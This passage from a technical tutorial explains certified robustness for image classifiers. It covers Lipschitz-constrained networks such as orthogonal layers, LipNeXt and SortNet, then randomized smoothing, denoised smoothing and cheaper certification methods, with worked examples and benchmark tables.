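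The first layer of the small network computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Their squares add up to 2(x1² + x2²), so the layer stretches every vector by exactly √2. The margin 1 − h1 + h2 contributes another factor of √2, which gives L ≤ 2. At (0.5, 0) the margin is 1, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5, which equals the true radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, this guarantees a radius of only 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, although the true ℓ∞ radius is also 0.5.

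At (−1, 0) the margin is again 1, so the certificate is still 0.5, but the nearest error is 1.41 away. The bound assumes the margin could fall at its steepest rate from the start, but the margin is flat around (−1, 0).

With more than two classes, it is easier to bound the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of logits. If that list moves by an ℓ2 distance c, the gap between two logits shrinks most when one falls by c/√2 and the other rises by c/√2, a total of √2·c. In the ℓ∞ norm each logit can move by c, for a total of 2c. The certified radii are therefore

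m(x)/(√2·L) for ℓ2 and m(x)/(2L) for ℓ∞,

where L is now the constant of the logits in the same norm. If a 1-Lipschitz network (one with L = 1) gave the cat picture its logits of 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the margin of 1.5 would certify an ℓ2 radius of 1.06. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, emphasise that this costs a single evaluation of the network.

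### Why the product is loose for ordinary networks

Layers often stretch different directions, so the product of their spectral norms can be much larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each has a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The error compounds with depth. Delattre and Cao give the example of a 110-layer linear network with a true constant of about 235 and a product of about 10^10, which corresponds to an average norm of only 1.23 per layer.

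ReLUs also make the product bound looser. A network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two layers that each have norm √2. The product of the norms is 2, but the network's true Lipschitz constant is 1 because the two units are never active at the same time. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the product bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation, so it does not depend on the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1.

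Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) therefore bounds it from below by the steepest slope at sampled inputs and from above by the product of the layers' norms, though only the upper bound can support a certificate.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant would often give a tiny radius, because ordinary training does not limit the network's slopes. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for an ordinary ResNet-56. The margin is 10.2 at the image itself and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

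### Orthogonal layers and the Cayley transform

Dividing every weight matrix by its spectral norm makes each layer 1-Lipschitz, but it limits only the direction the matrix stretches most, so signals in other directions can still shrink. If a signal shrinks to 90% of its length at each of 32 layers, only about 3% of its original length is left at the end. The network's output then changes much less than the bound allows, and its margins are small.

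An orthogonal matrix Q satisfies QᵀQ = I and preserves the length of every vector. A product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm is 1, which is exactly the product of the individual norms. The bound was exact at (0.5, 0) because the small network's first layer is √2 times an orthogonal matrix.

Gradient descent does not keep a matrix orthogonal. Adding a penalty on QᵀQ − I to the loss brings it close, but not exactly there. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, instead train an unrestricted matrix B and compute Q from it:

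A = B − Bᵀ, Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of Q is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). The matrices I + A and I − A commute, so QᵀQ = I. The matrix I + A is always invertible. If (I + A)v = 0, then vᵀv = 0 because vᵀAv = 0 for every vector v, and so v = 0.

For a 2×2 matrix, A has a in the top right corner and −a in the bottom left. With a = 0.5, the rows of Q are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation by about 53 degrees. The transform cannot produce matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, such as the small network's first layer divided by √2, which is a reflection. Swapping the two hidden units turns this matrix into a rotation by 45 degrees, which the transform gives at a ≈ 0.414.

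Image networks mostly use convolutions, which apply the same small grid of weights at every position. A Fourier transform splits a convolution into one small matrix per frequency, and Trockman and Kolter apply the Cayley transform to each matrix. For a 32×32 image, this means inverting 1,024 matrices at every training step. The convolution must also wrap around at the image's edges, and the layer cannot skip pixels to shrink the image.

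The matrix exponential I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is an alternative to the Cayley transform. It too is orthogonal whenever Aᵀ = −A.

### Activations that preserve length

ReLU undermines orthogonal layers because a unit that is off passes on no gradient. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activations, like ReLU, are 1-Lipschitz and never decrease. They proved that if such a network's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere, the network is a linear function, so these networks cannot compute even |x|.

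Their remedy, GroupSort, divides the units of a layer into groups and sorts the values within each group. With groups of two, it replaces each pair by its maximum and minimum and is called MaxMin or MinMax. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of both the signal and the gradient. For example, a network with two linear layers can compute |x|. The first layer outputs (x, −x)/√2, MinMax turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and the second layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have norm 1, and the resulting function has Lipschitz constant 1.

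Anil and colleagues tested how well such networks approximate steep cones in 512 dimensions, on a score where 1.00 is perfect. With three layers, ReLU scored 0.46, MinMax 0.72 and sorting the whole layer 1.00. With seven layers, MinMax rose to 0.88 but ReLU only to 0.49.

### Training for margin

Once L is fixed, only a larger margin can enlarge the certificate. Certifying an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 in a 1-Lipschitz network requires a margin above √2 × 36/255 ≈ 0.20. A hinge loss penalises margins below this target and is zero for images that meet it. Another common loss subtracts the target from the correct logit before applying cross-entropy, so an image with a margin of 0.30 is treated as if its margin were 0.10. As in IBP training, a value of this loss below log 2 proves that the image is robust at the target radius.

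Other losses differ in where they concentrate training. According to Brau and colleagues, GloRo adds an extra class that scores highest whenever the margin falls short of the target, EMMA adjusts the target to the strongest competing class, and a "logit annealing" loss puts less weight on images that already have ample margin. The emphasis matters because robust balls around images of different classes cannot overlap, so enlarging one may require shrinking another.

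### The cost in expressiveness

Requiring every layer to be 1-Lipschitz restricts which classifications a network can produce, whereas limiting L alone does not, since dividing all logits by a constant changes no prediction. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function if the weights are constrained in the ℓ∞ norm, but left the ℓ2 case open. Residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can avoid the limits of ReLU. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that 1-Lipschitz networks of this kind can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Classifiers have several outputs, however, and none of these theorems guarantees that training will find a good approximation.

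The constraint also rules out standard attention, the central operation of transformers. Attention multiplies the input by itself, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows. Lipschitz substitutes exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### LipNeXt

Until recently, 1-Lipschitz networks were small and gained little from added size. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) removed two computationally intensive steps: computing orthogonal matrices from unrestricted ones, and making convolutions orthogonal.

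LipNeXt stores orthogonal matrices and updates them directly. It keeps only the part of the gradient tangent to the set of orthogonal matrices, converts it to a small matrix Δ with Δᵀ = −Δ, and multiplies the current matrix by exp(Δ). Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, the product is too. Because the steps are small, a few terms of the series for exp(Δ) approximate it well enough, and the smallest steps need only I + Δ + Δ²/2.

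Truncating the series introduces a small error. For a 2×2 matrix at the limit where LipNeXt still uses three terms, one step stretches lengths by about two parts in ten million. These errors can build up over thousands of steps, so after each epoch the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

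The other change replaces convolutions with shifts. Moving a channel (one layer of values across the image) by one pixel, with wrap-around, only reorders its values and so preserves length. No other single-channel convolution with the usual 3×3 grid of weights preserves length on images at least five pixels wide and high. Hu and colleagues offer a proof for all single-channel convolutions, but that claim is too broad, since the weights (−1, 1, 1, 1)/2 also preserve length on a row of four pixels.

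Each LipNeXt block mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in one of four directions, and undoes the mixing. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Absolute value can reproduce MinMax, because max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2 and min(a, b) = (a + b − |a − b|)/2. Without shifts the network cannot combine information from different positions, and certified accuracy fell to 53.6%. Shifting every channel gave 67.4%, perhaps because the network then lost information about position.

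The table compares LipNeXt with three earlier Lipschitz-based designs, using figures Hu and colleagues report. "Generated" means training included images from a diffusion model.

| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Cayley | 21 million | 74.6 | 61.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 |
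| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | BRONet, generated | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | LipNeXt, generated | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | BRONet, generated | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet, 1 | LiResNet | 51 million | 18.8 | 14.2 |
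| ImageNet, 1 | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At equal size, LipNeXt is barely better than BRONet. Its main advantage is that it can grow with little extra compute. On the same machine, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million. LipNeXt's eight-point gain at radius 1, where researchers usually test randomized smoothing, is over a network about forty times smaller. At 36/255, LipNeXt leads the best earlier result by only half a point, though it doesn't use generated images.

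Certified accuracy keeps rising as networks get wider, but adding depth helps little. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues raised the width of a 32-layer network from 1,024 to 2,048 and then 4,096 channels, and certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 26.2% and then 30.0%. Each doubling of width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. At a fixed width, going from 32 to 64 layers added only 0.7 points, and 128 layers did no better than 64. On the full ImageNet, going from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at radius 1.

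A larger network helps less when data are scarce. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the 256-million-parameter network certified more images than the smaller one at radius 36/255 but fewer at 108/255 (43.3% compared with 45.9%). Hu and colleagues attribute the losses from further scaling to robust overfitting. With generated images, the largest network was best at every radius.

At a radius of 108/255, the older AOL network still has the highest certified accuracy without generated images, 49.0%, but its clean accuracy is only 71.6%. Part of this difference comes from AOL's training loss, which favours large margins and therefore large certified radii.

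### SortNet and the ℓ∞ norm

These networks are of little use against ℓ∞ perturbations. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 ball needs a radius of 1.74 to cover the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, much larger than the ℓ2 radius of 108/255 (0.42). A better approach is to make the network 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm.

For ordinary layers, this means that the absolute weights of each unit may add up to at most 1. Suppose a network must detect whether any of d inputs is 1 when all the others are 0. In a single linear unit, at least one input has an absolute weight of 1/d or less, so switching that input on changes the output by at most 1/d. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that adding layers does not help. On some data sets of this kind, no such network can certify a radius above 1/(2d), whatever activation it applies to each unit. For the 784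 pixels of an MNIST image, that is about 0.0006.

The function max(x1, …, xd) solves the same task with a radius of 0.5, and it is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. A MinMax network can compute this maximum by comparing values in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, but it needs more than ten layers for 784 inputs. Earlier researchers used at most four layers because deeper MinMax networks were hard to train. One of their networks had 97.0% clean accuracy on MNIST but only 2.0% certified accuracy at ε = 0.3.

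Each SortNet unit adds its own constant to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and computes a weighted sum. If no input changes by more than ε, no sorted value does either. The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, so the output also changes by at most ε.

Sorting thousands of values for every unit would be slow, so Zhang and colleagues fix the weight of the i-th largest value at (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. During training, they drop each value at random with probability ρ and take the maximum of the rest. The i-th largest value is the maximum exactly when it is kept and all the larger ones are dropped, and the probability of this equals its weight. The expected maximum is therefore the weighted sum. With ρ = 0.5 and values 3, 2 and 1, both are 1.5 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 2.125.

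On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SortNet reached 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, and certifying the whole test set took eight seconds. ReLU networks still reach only about 35% to 36% certified accuracy at this radius. Melis and colleagues, whose AD-CERT has the best certified accuracy among the ReLU networks they compare, acknowledge that SortNet's is higher in this setting. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also calls SortNet the best-performing 1-Lipschitz design. Most of the advantage may come from the maximum alone, since an earlier network with ρ = 0 and a carefully tuned training schedule had already reached 40.06% certified accuracy.

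Other methods achieve higher certified accuracy than SortNet at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SortNet's best certified accuracy is 56.94%, compared with 66.04% for the ReLU network trained with MTL-IBP. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it is 18.18%, compared with 30.67%. One possible reason is that SortNet's layers are fully connected and do not use the spatial layout of an image. Zhang and colleagues list a convolutional version as future work.

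A tighter verifier would hardly improve the certified accuracy at 8/255. SortNet's accuracy under PGD is 41.50%, so at most 1.11% of the test images could be robust but uncertified.

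## Certificates from random noise

The certificates so far depend on a network's internals, such as its weights or Lipschitz constant. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works with a network of any size or design. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the network on each copy and takes a vote. A small adversarial change hardly affects the vote because the noise is much larger. On ImageNet, noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.25 per value has an ℓ2 length of about 97, while most certified radii are below 3.

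A network's accuracy under random noise is a poor measure of its robustness to attacks. But if the network usually gives the right answer on noisy copies of an input, a vote over its answers on those copies is provably robust to every small attack on that input.

### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g gives x the label that f is most likely to give to x + η, where each entry of η is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Call this label A and its probability pA. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if pA is above 1/2, g keeps its answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

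R = σΦ⁻¹(pA).

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. For example, Φ(2) ≈ 0.977, so a vote share of 97.7% gives a radius of 2σ.

The proof bounds how many votes A could lose if an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, given only that f answers A for a share pA of the noisy copies of x.

1. Moving the input makes some noisy copies more likely and others less likely. For a copy z, the new probability density divided by the old one is exp((δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2)/σ²), which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ.
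2. A loses the most votes if f answers A exactly where this ratio is lowest. That region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Any other region with the same pA swaps some of these points for points with a higher ratio, and so keeps more votes after the move.
3. For A to have a share of pA before the move, the boundary must be at distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. The move brings the input closer to it by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ).
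4. This is above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

No proof that uses only pA, the probability that f returns the top class under noise, can give a larger radius, because f might be a half-space classifier with the same pA, and its smoothed prediction changes just beyond that radius. For a linear network with two classes, smoothing leaves every prediction unchanged, and the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary.

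The small network makes an error where x2 ≥ 0.5 and x1 + x2 ≥ 1. Noise with σ = 0.25 added to the input (0.5, 0) lands in that region about 1.4% of the time, so pA ≈ 0.9855 and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.25 × 2.184 ≈ 0.546.

The certified radius can exceed the base network's radius at this input, which is only 0.5, because the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. At (0.5, 0.5) the base network has a tie, which counts as an error. But the errors around that point fill a wedge of 135 degrees, so B gets only 135/360 = 37.5% of the votes there and the smoothed classifier still predicts A. The smoothed classifier's nearest error is about 0.56 from (0.5, 0), slightly beyond the certified radius.

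With more than two classes, the full theorem also uses pB, the probability of the runner-up:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Researchers usually replace pB with its largest possible value, 1 − pA, which gives the simpler formula. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simpler formula gives no certificate when pA is below 1/2, which is more common with heavy noise. If A gets 45% of the votes and no other class gets more than 20%, the simpler formula certifies nothing, while the full one certifies a radius of 0.36σ.

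*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gave a second proof that resembles the Lipschitz certificates of the previous section. It showed that Φ⁻¹(pA), as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. This function is zero when A's share is 1/2, so dividing its value by 1/σ gives the same radius. Smoothing thus imposes a Lipschitz bound without restricting the network's layers.

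### From differential privacy to a tight bound

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer et al., 2018) introduced the first certificates of this kind. Differential privacy adds noise to a computation so that a small change to its input can change the probabilities of its outputs only by a limited amount. It is usually used to hide any one person's record in a database, but Lecuyer and colleagues treated pixels like records. Their method, PixelDP, adds a noise layer to the network, averages the scores over many runs, and certifies a prediction if the top score's lead is too large for an attacker to erase under the privacy bound.

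PixelDP produced the first certified classifier for ImageNet, but its bound was loose. Li and colleagues improved the bound with tools from information theory, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares. On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, PixelDP certified 16% of the images, and Cohen and colleagues certified 49%.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from samples:

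1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the guess for A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A. Using new copies keeps the choice of label from biasing the count.
3. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound on pA, which is the value of pA at which a count this high or higher would have a probability of exactly α. They use α = 0.001.
4. If the bound is above 1/2, put it into the radius formula in place of pA. Otherwise abstain.

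For any given input, the chance that this procedure returns a false certificate is at most α. With α = 0.001, a test set of 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average. The calculation assumes exact normal noise, which computers only approximate. A later section discusses this problem.

Sampling reduces the certified radius. If 98,553 of the 100,000 noisy copies of (0.5, 0) are classified as A, the lower bound on the probability of A is about 0.984 and the radius falls from 0.546 to 0.538. With 986 out of 1,000, the radius would be only 0.47.

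The number of samples limits the certified radius even when all n copies vote for A, because the lower bound on pA is then α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. The limit grows very slowly with n, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples. Because the limit is proportional to σ, it rules out very small amounts of noise. With σ = 0.1, the exact radius at (0.5, 0) would be 0.51, but 100,000 samples cannot certify more than 0.38.

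A user who wants only a label can use far fewer copies. Cohen and colleagues return the leading label if it is significantly ahead of the runner-up, and abstain otherwise. If 100 copies are split between two labels, the leader needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per image, was right on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

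An attacker can often force the system to abstain without exceeding the certified radius. Just inside that radius, A's true share may be barely above half. The certificate guarantees that A would win a vote with infinitely many copies, but a vote with 100 copies will often be too close to call.

### Training for the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but it gives no useful guarantee if the classifier fails under noise. Ordinary networks do fail, because noisy images look very different from their training images. Cohen and colleagues, following Lecuyer and colleagues, therefore train on images with the same amount of noise as the certificate uses. Such training hardly protects a network used on its own against attacks, but it works here because the network only has to classify noisy images correctly, and the vote provides the protection against attacks.

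Salman and colleagues improved on this with SmoothAdv, which brings adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. For each image, PGD looks for a nearby point x′ that maximises

−log(average of F(x′ + η)),

where F is the probability that the base network gives to the correct class, and the average is over one to eight noise samples. The network then trains on x′ with the same noise samples added.

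The order of the logarithm and the average matters. If the attack averages −log F instead, a noisy copy with a correct-class probability of 0.1 has nine times the weight of a copy with 0.9. The attack then concentrates on copies the network already gets wrong, so it changes few votes. Cohen and colleagues had tried that version and found it ineffective.

SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. Adversarially training only the base network gave noticeably worse certificates. Other methods, such as MACER, train directly for a larger certified radius, though Sun and colleagues showed that a classifier can achieve a higher average certified radius while doing worse on hard images.

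### Removing the noise first

Denoised smoothing avoids retraining the classifier. It runs each noisy copy through a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier.

Early versions did poorly because the denoisers were not good enough. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, noticed that diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps, already train for exactly this job. At step t, a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √α_t plus noise with variance 1 − α_t. To match smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, one picks the step where

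σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t

and multiplies the noisy image by √α_t. For σ = 1, this means α_t = 0.5 and a factor of 0.71. (Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so this is equivalent to σ = 0.5 on the usual scale.)

Carlini and colleagues then run the diffusion model once to estimate the whole clean image, instead of removing the noise gradually. This is much faster, and ordinary classifiers are also more accurate on the result. The researchers suggest that further steps can only lose information about the original, because each step adds some new noise and the model has to invent details to replace those the noise covers.

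The table shows the certified accuracies they collected for ImageNet, in per cent. Each entry uses the best of up to three noise levels, and the clean accuracy is for the model used at radius 0.5. DRT is a training method from 2021.

| Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP | 33.0 | 16.0 | – | – | – |
| Training on noisy images | 67.0 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
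| SmoothAdv | 65.0 | 56.0 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| DRT | 52.2 | 46.8 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
| Earlier denoised smoothing | 60.0 | 33.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser | 82.8 | 71.1 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The diffusion denoiser is far ahead at radius 0.5 but well behind at radius 3. Some of its lead comes from a stronger classifier, a 305-million-parameter transformer with 88.6% accuracy on clean images, and its networks were trained on extra data. At radius 1 it certifies 54.3% of images, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, although LipNeXt's certificates need only one evaluation and have no failure probability.

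Two newer methods improve on these results. The first, from *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025), trains a single network to do both jobs. The network first learns to give similar internal representations to versions of the same image with slightly different amounts of noise, and different representations to different images. It then learns the class labels. On ImageNet, this method beat that of Carlini and colleagues by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, and it reduced the computation needed for certification by a factor of 85.

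The second deals with the denoiser's errors. If the noise is ε and the denoiser estimates it as ε̂, the classifier receives the clean image plus σ(ε − ε̂). This error grows with σ and can produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, use gradient steps to find noise whose denoised image the classifier is most likely to get wrong, then train the classifier on that image. They report the best certified accuracy so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

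### The trade-off set by the noise level

A larger σ allows larger radii but hides more of the image. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion denoiser with σ = 0.25 has 86.6% clean accuracy and certifies 57.0% of images at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certifies 19.3% at radius 1, but its clean accuracy falls to 48.0%.

Noise can also eliminate a class from the smoothed classifier's predictions. In the small network, the inputs labelled B form a 135-degree wedge, which is narrower than a half-plane. The base network and the smoothed classifier both put (0.5, 1) in class B while σ is below about 1.4. Above that, most noisy copies fall outside the wedge, and the smoothed classifier predicts A. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) finds that, for such regions, the certified radius first grows with σ, then shrinks to zero as the region disappears. This happens at a smaller σ for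 narrower regions. For a class that occupies a bounded region, the largest possible radius also falls as the number of dimensions rises.

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose σ separately for each input. If done carelessly, this could let an attacker move the input to a place where the system chooses a different σ and the vote changes. The paper proves that the usual certificate still holds if σ is constant throughout the certified ball.

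A second smoothed classifier, whose "labels" are noise levels such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1, can choose σ for each input. It picks σ by a vote and certifies a radius within which that choice cannot change. The main classifier then votes using the chosen σ and certifies its own radius, and the final certificate is the smaller of the two. Each stage gets half of the allowed failure probability, which lowers the largest radius that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. Certification takes about 60% longer than with a fixed σ.

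The abstract gives gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% on ImageNet at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5. These are relative gains over Multiscale, an earlier method that also adapts the noise. A comparison with fixed noise looks different. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent, with radius 0 standing for clean accuracy:

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
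| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Fixed noise of 0.5 is still slightly better up to radius 1.5, but it certifies nothing at radius 2. The dual method is useful to someone who needs certificates at both small and large radii from one system. (An unrelated method in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) has the same name, but it smooths in a space with fewer dimensions.)

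### The ℓ∞ norm in high dimensions

Smoothing with Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 certificates, which are weak in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on ImageNet guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.5/√150,528 ≈ 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step, while the usual ℓ∞ test radius is four steps.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other norms. Three papers from 2020 largely ended that hope for ℓ∞. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, proved that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have a variance at least on the order of dε² in 99% of the pixels, where d is the number of input values. The standard deviation in those pixels must therefore be at least on the order of √d · ε, which is 1.74 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where pixel values only range from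 0 to 1. This figure is only a guide to the scale, because the theorem leaves out a constant factor that depends on how one-sided the vote is.

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) showed that when noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every pixel, the largest certifiable radius in the ℓp norm shrinks as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p) for p above 2. For ℓ∞ this is 1/√d. Normal noise has the same rate, so other distributions of this type offer no real advantage as d grows. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) found that the best noise for each norm has level sets shaped like a Wulff crystal, a form physicists use to describe crystal growth. These shapes improve certificates in some norms but do not remove the dependence on dimension for ℓ∞.

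Adding pixels does not always shrink the certified ℓ∞ radius. Cohen and colleagues note that a high-resolution image stays recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and noise averages out over them. If an image has four times as many pixels along each side, averaging blocks of 16 cuts the noise by a factor of four. The image can then tolerate four times the σ. Since √d also grows by a factor of four, the ℓ∞ radius stays the same. The limit therefore matters most when each pixel carries information that its neighbours do not.

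The proofs also apply only to certificates that rely solely on the vote shares and hold for every base classifier. A method that uses the network's internal structure could do better, as SortNet does for small images.

### Cheaper certification

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 validation images at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. Some methods reduce the number of copies by stopping as soon as the radius is accurate enough, or by using fewer for easy images. These methods keep the original guarantee but still need many evaluations per image.

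A more radical approach trains a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the outcome of the vote from the clean image. This prediction alone is not a certificate, because the predicted radius can be too large. In *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the surrogate's radii were larger than those found by sampling for 19% to 23% of the test images, with an average error of 27% to 37% on those images.

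RRISE corrects for this with conformal calibration, which uses a held-out set of images to measure how far the surrogate overestimates. For each image, Park and colleagues compute a lower bound on the true vote share by ordinary sampling and subtract it from the surrogate's prediction. They then choose a safety margin large enough to cover nearly all of these differences and subtract it from every later prediction. If the surrogate predicts 0.986 and the margin is 0.02, the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.25 × Φ⁻¹(0.966) ≈ 0.456.

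RRISE replaces up to 10,000 evaluations with one and stays within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy from sampling. Preparing the training data takes so much sampling that the method saves computation only after about 100,000 images. A more serious limitation is that the *smoothed* classifier, not the surrogate, is certified to give the same answer throughout the ball. If a system runs only the surrogate, an attacker can look for a perturbation that fools it.

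In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace the noisy copies with a calculation. They approximate the network's features by a linear function near the input, which turns Gaussian noise in the pixels into Gaussian noise in the logits. They convert the distribution of the logits into a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities, and draw the votes from it. Drawing from it takes almost no computation, and on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi the method was up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing.

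The certificates can be wrong because they rely on a linear approximation. The Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the randomness of the draws, but not for any difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the real votes. At (−1, 0) in the small network, both units are off and their slopes are zero, so noise has no effect under the approximation. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 draws, the vote is unanimous and the certified radius is about 1.9, but the true smoothed classifier changes its answer at a distance of 1.5. Lin and colleagues offer a theoretical justification for their certificates, but this example shows that the approximation can fail badly when the noise reaches past a flat region.

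### Guarantees for each input and guarantees on average

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation. Their proxy certificate is a quick test, such as whether the network's confidence is above a threshold. They use calibration images to set the threshold so that the test rarely accepts an input whose label a perturbation has changed. Unlike RRISE, the calibration allows for inputs that an attacker has already perturbed.

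On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, with a permitted false-approval rate of 5%, the proxy certified 56.1% of the images. Ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies certified 70.1%. The proxy needs one evaluation and choosing the label by vote needs 50 more, so the total falls from 2,000 evaluations to 51. A second version runs the full procedure whenever the proxy rejects an image. It certified 72.4% with 829 evaluations on average.

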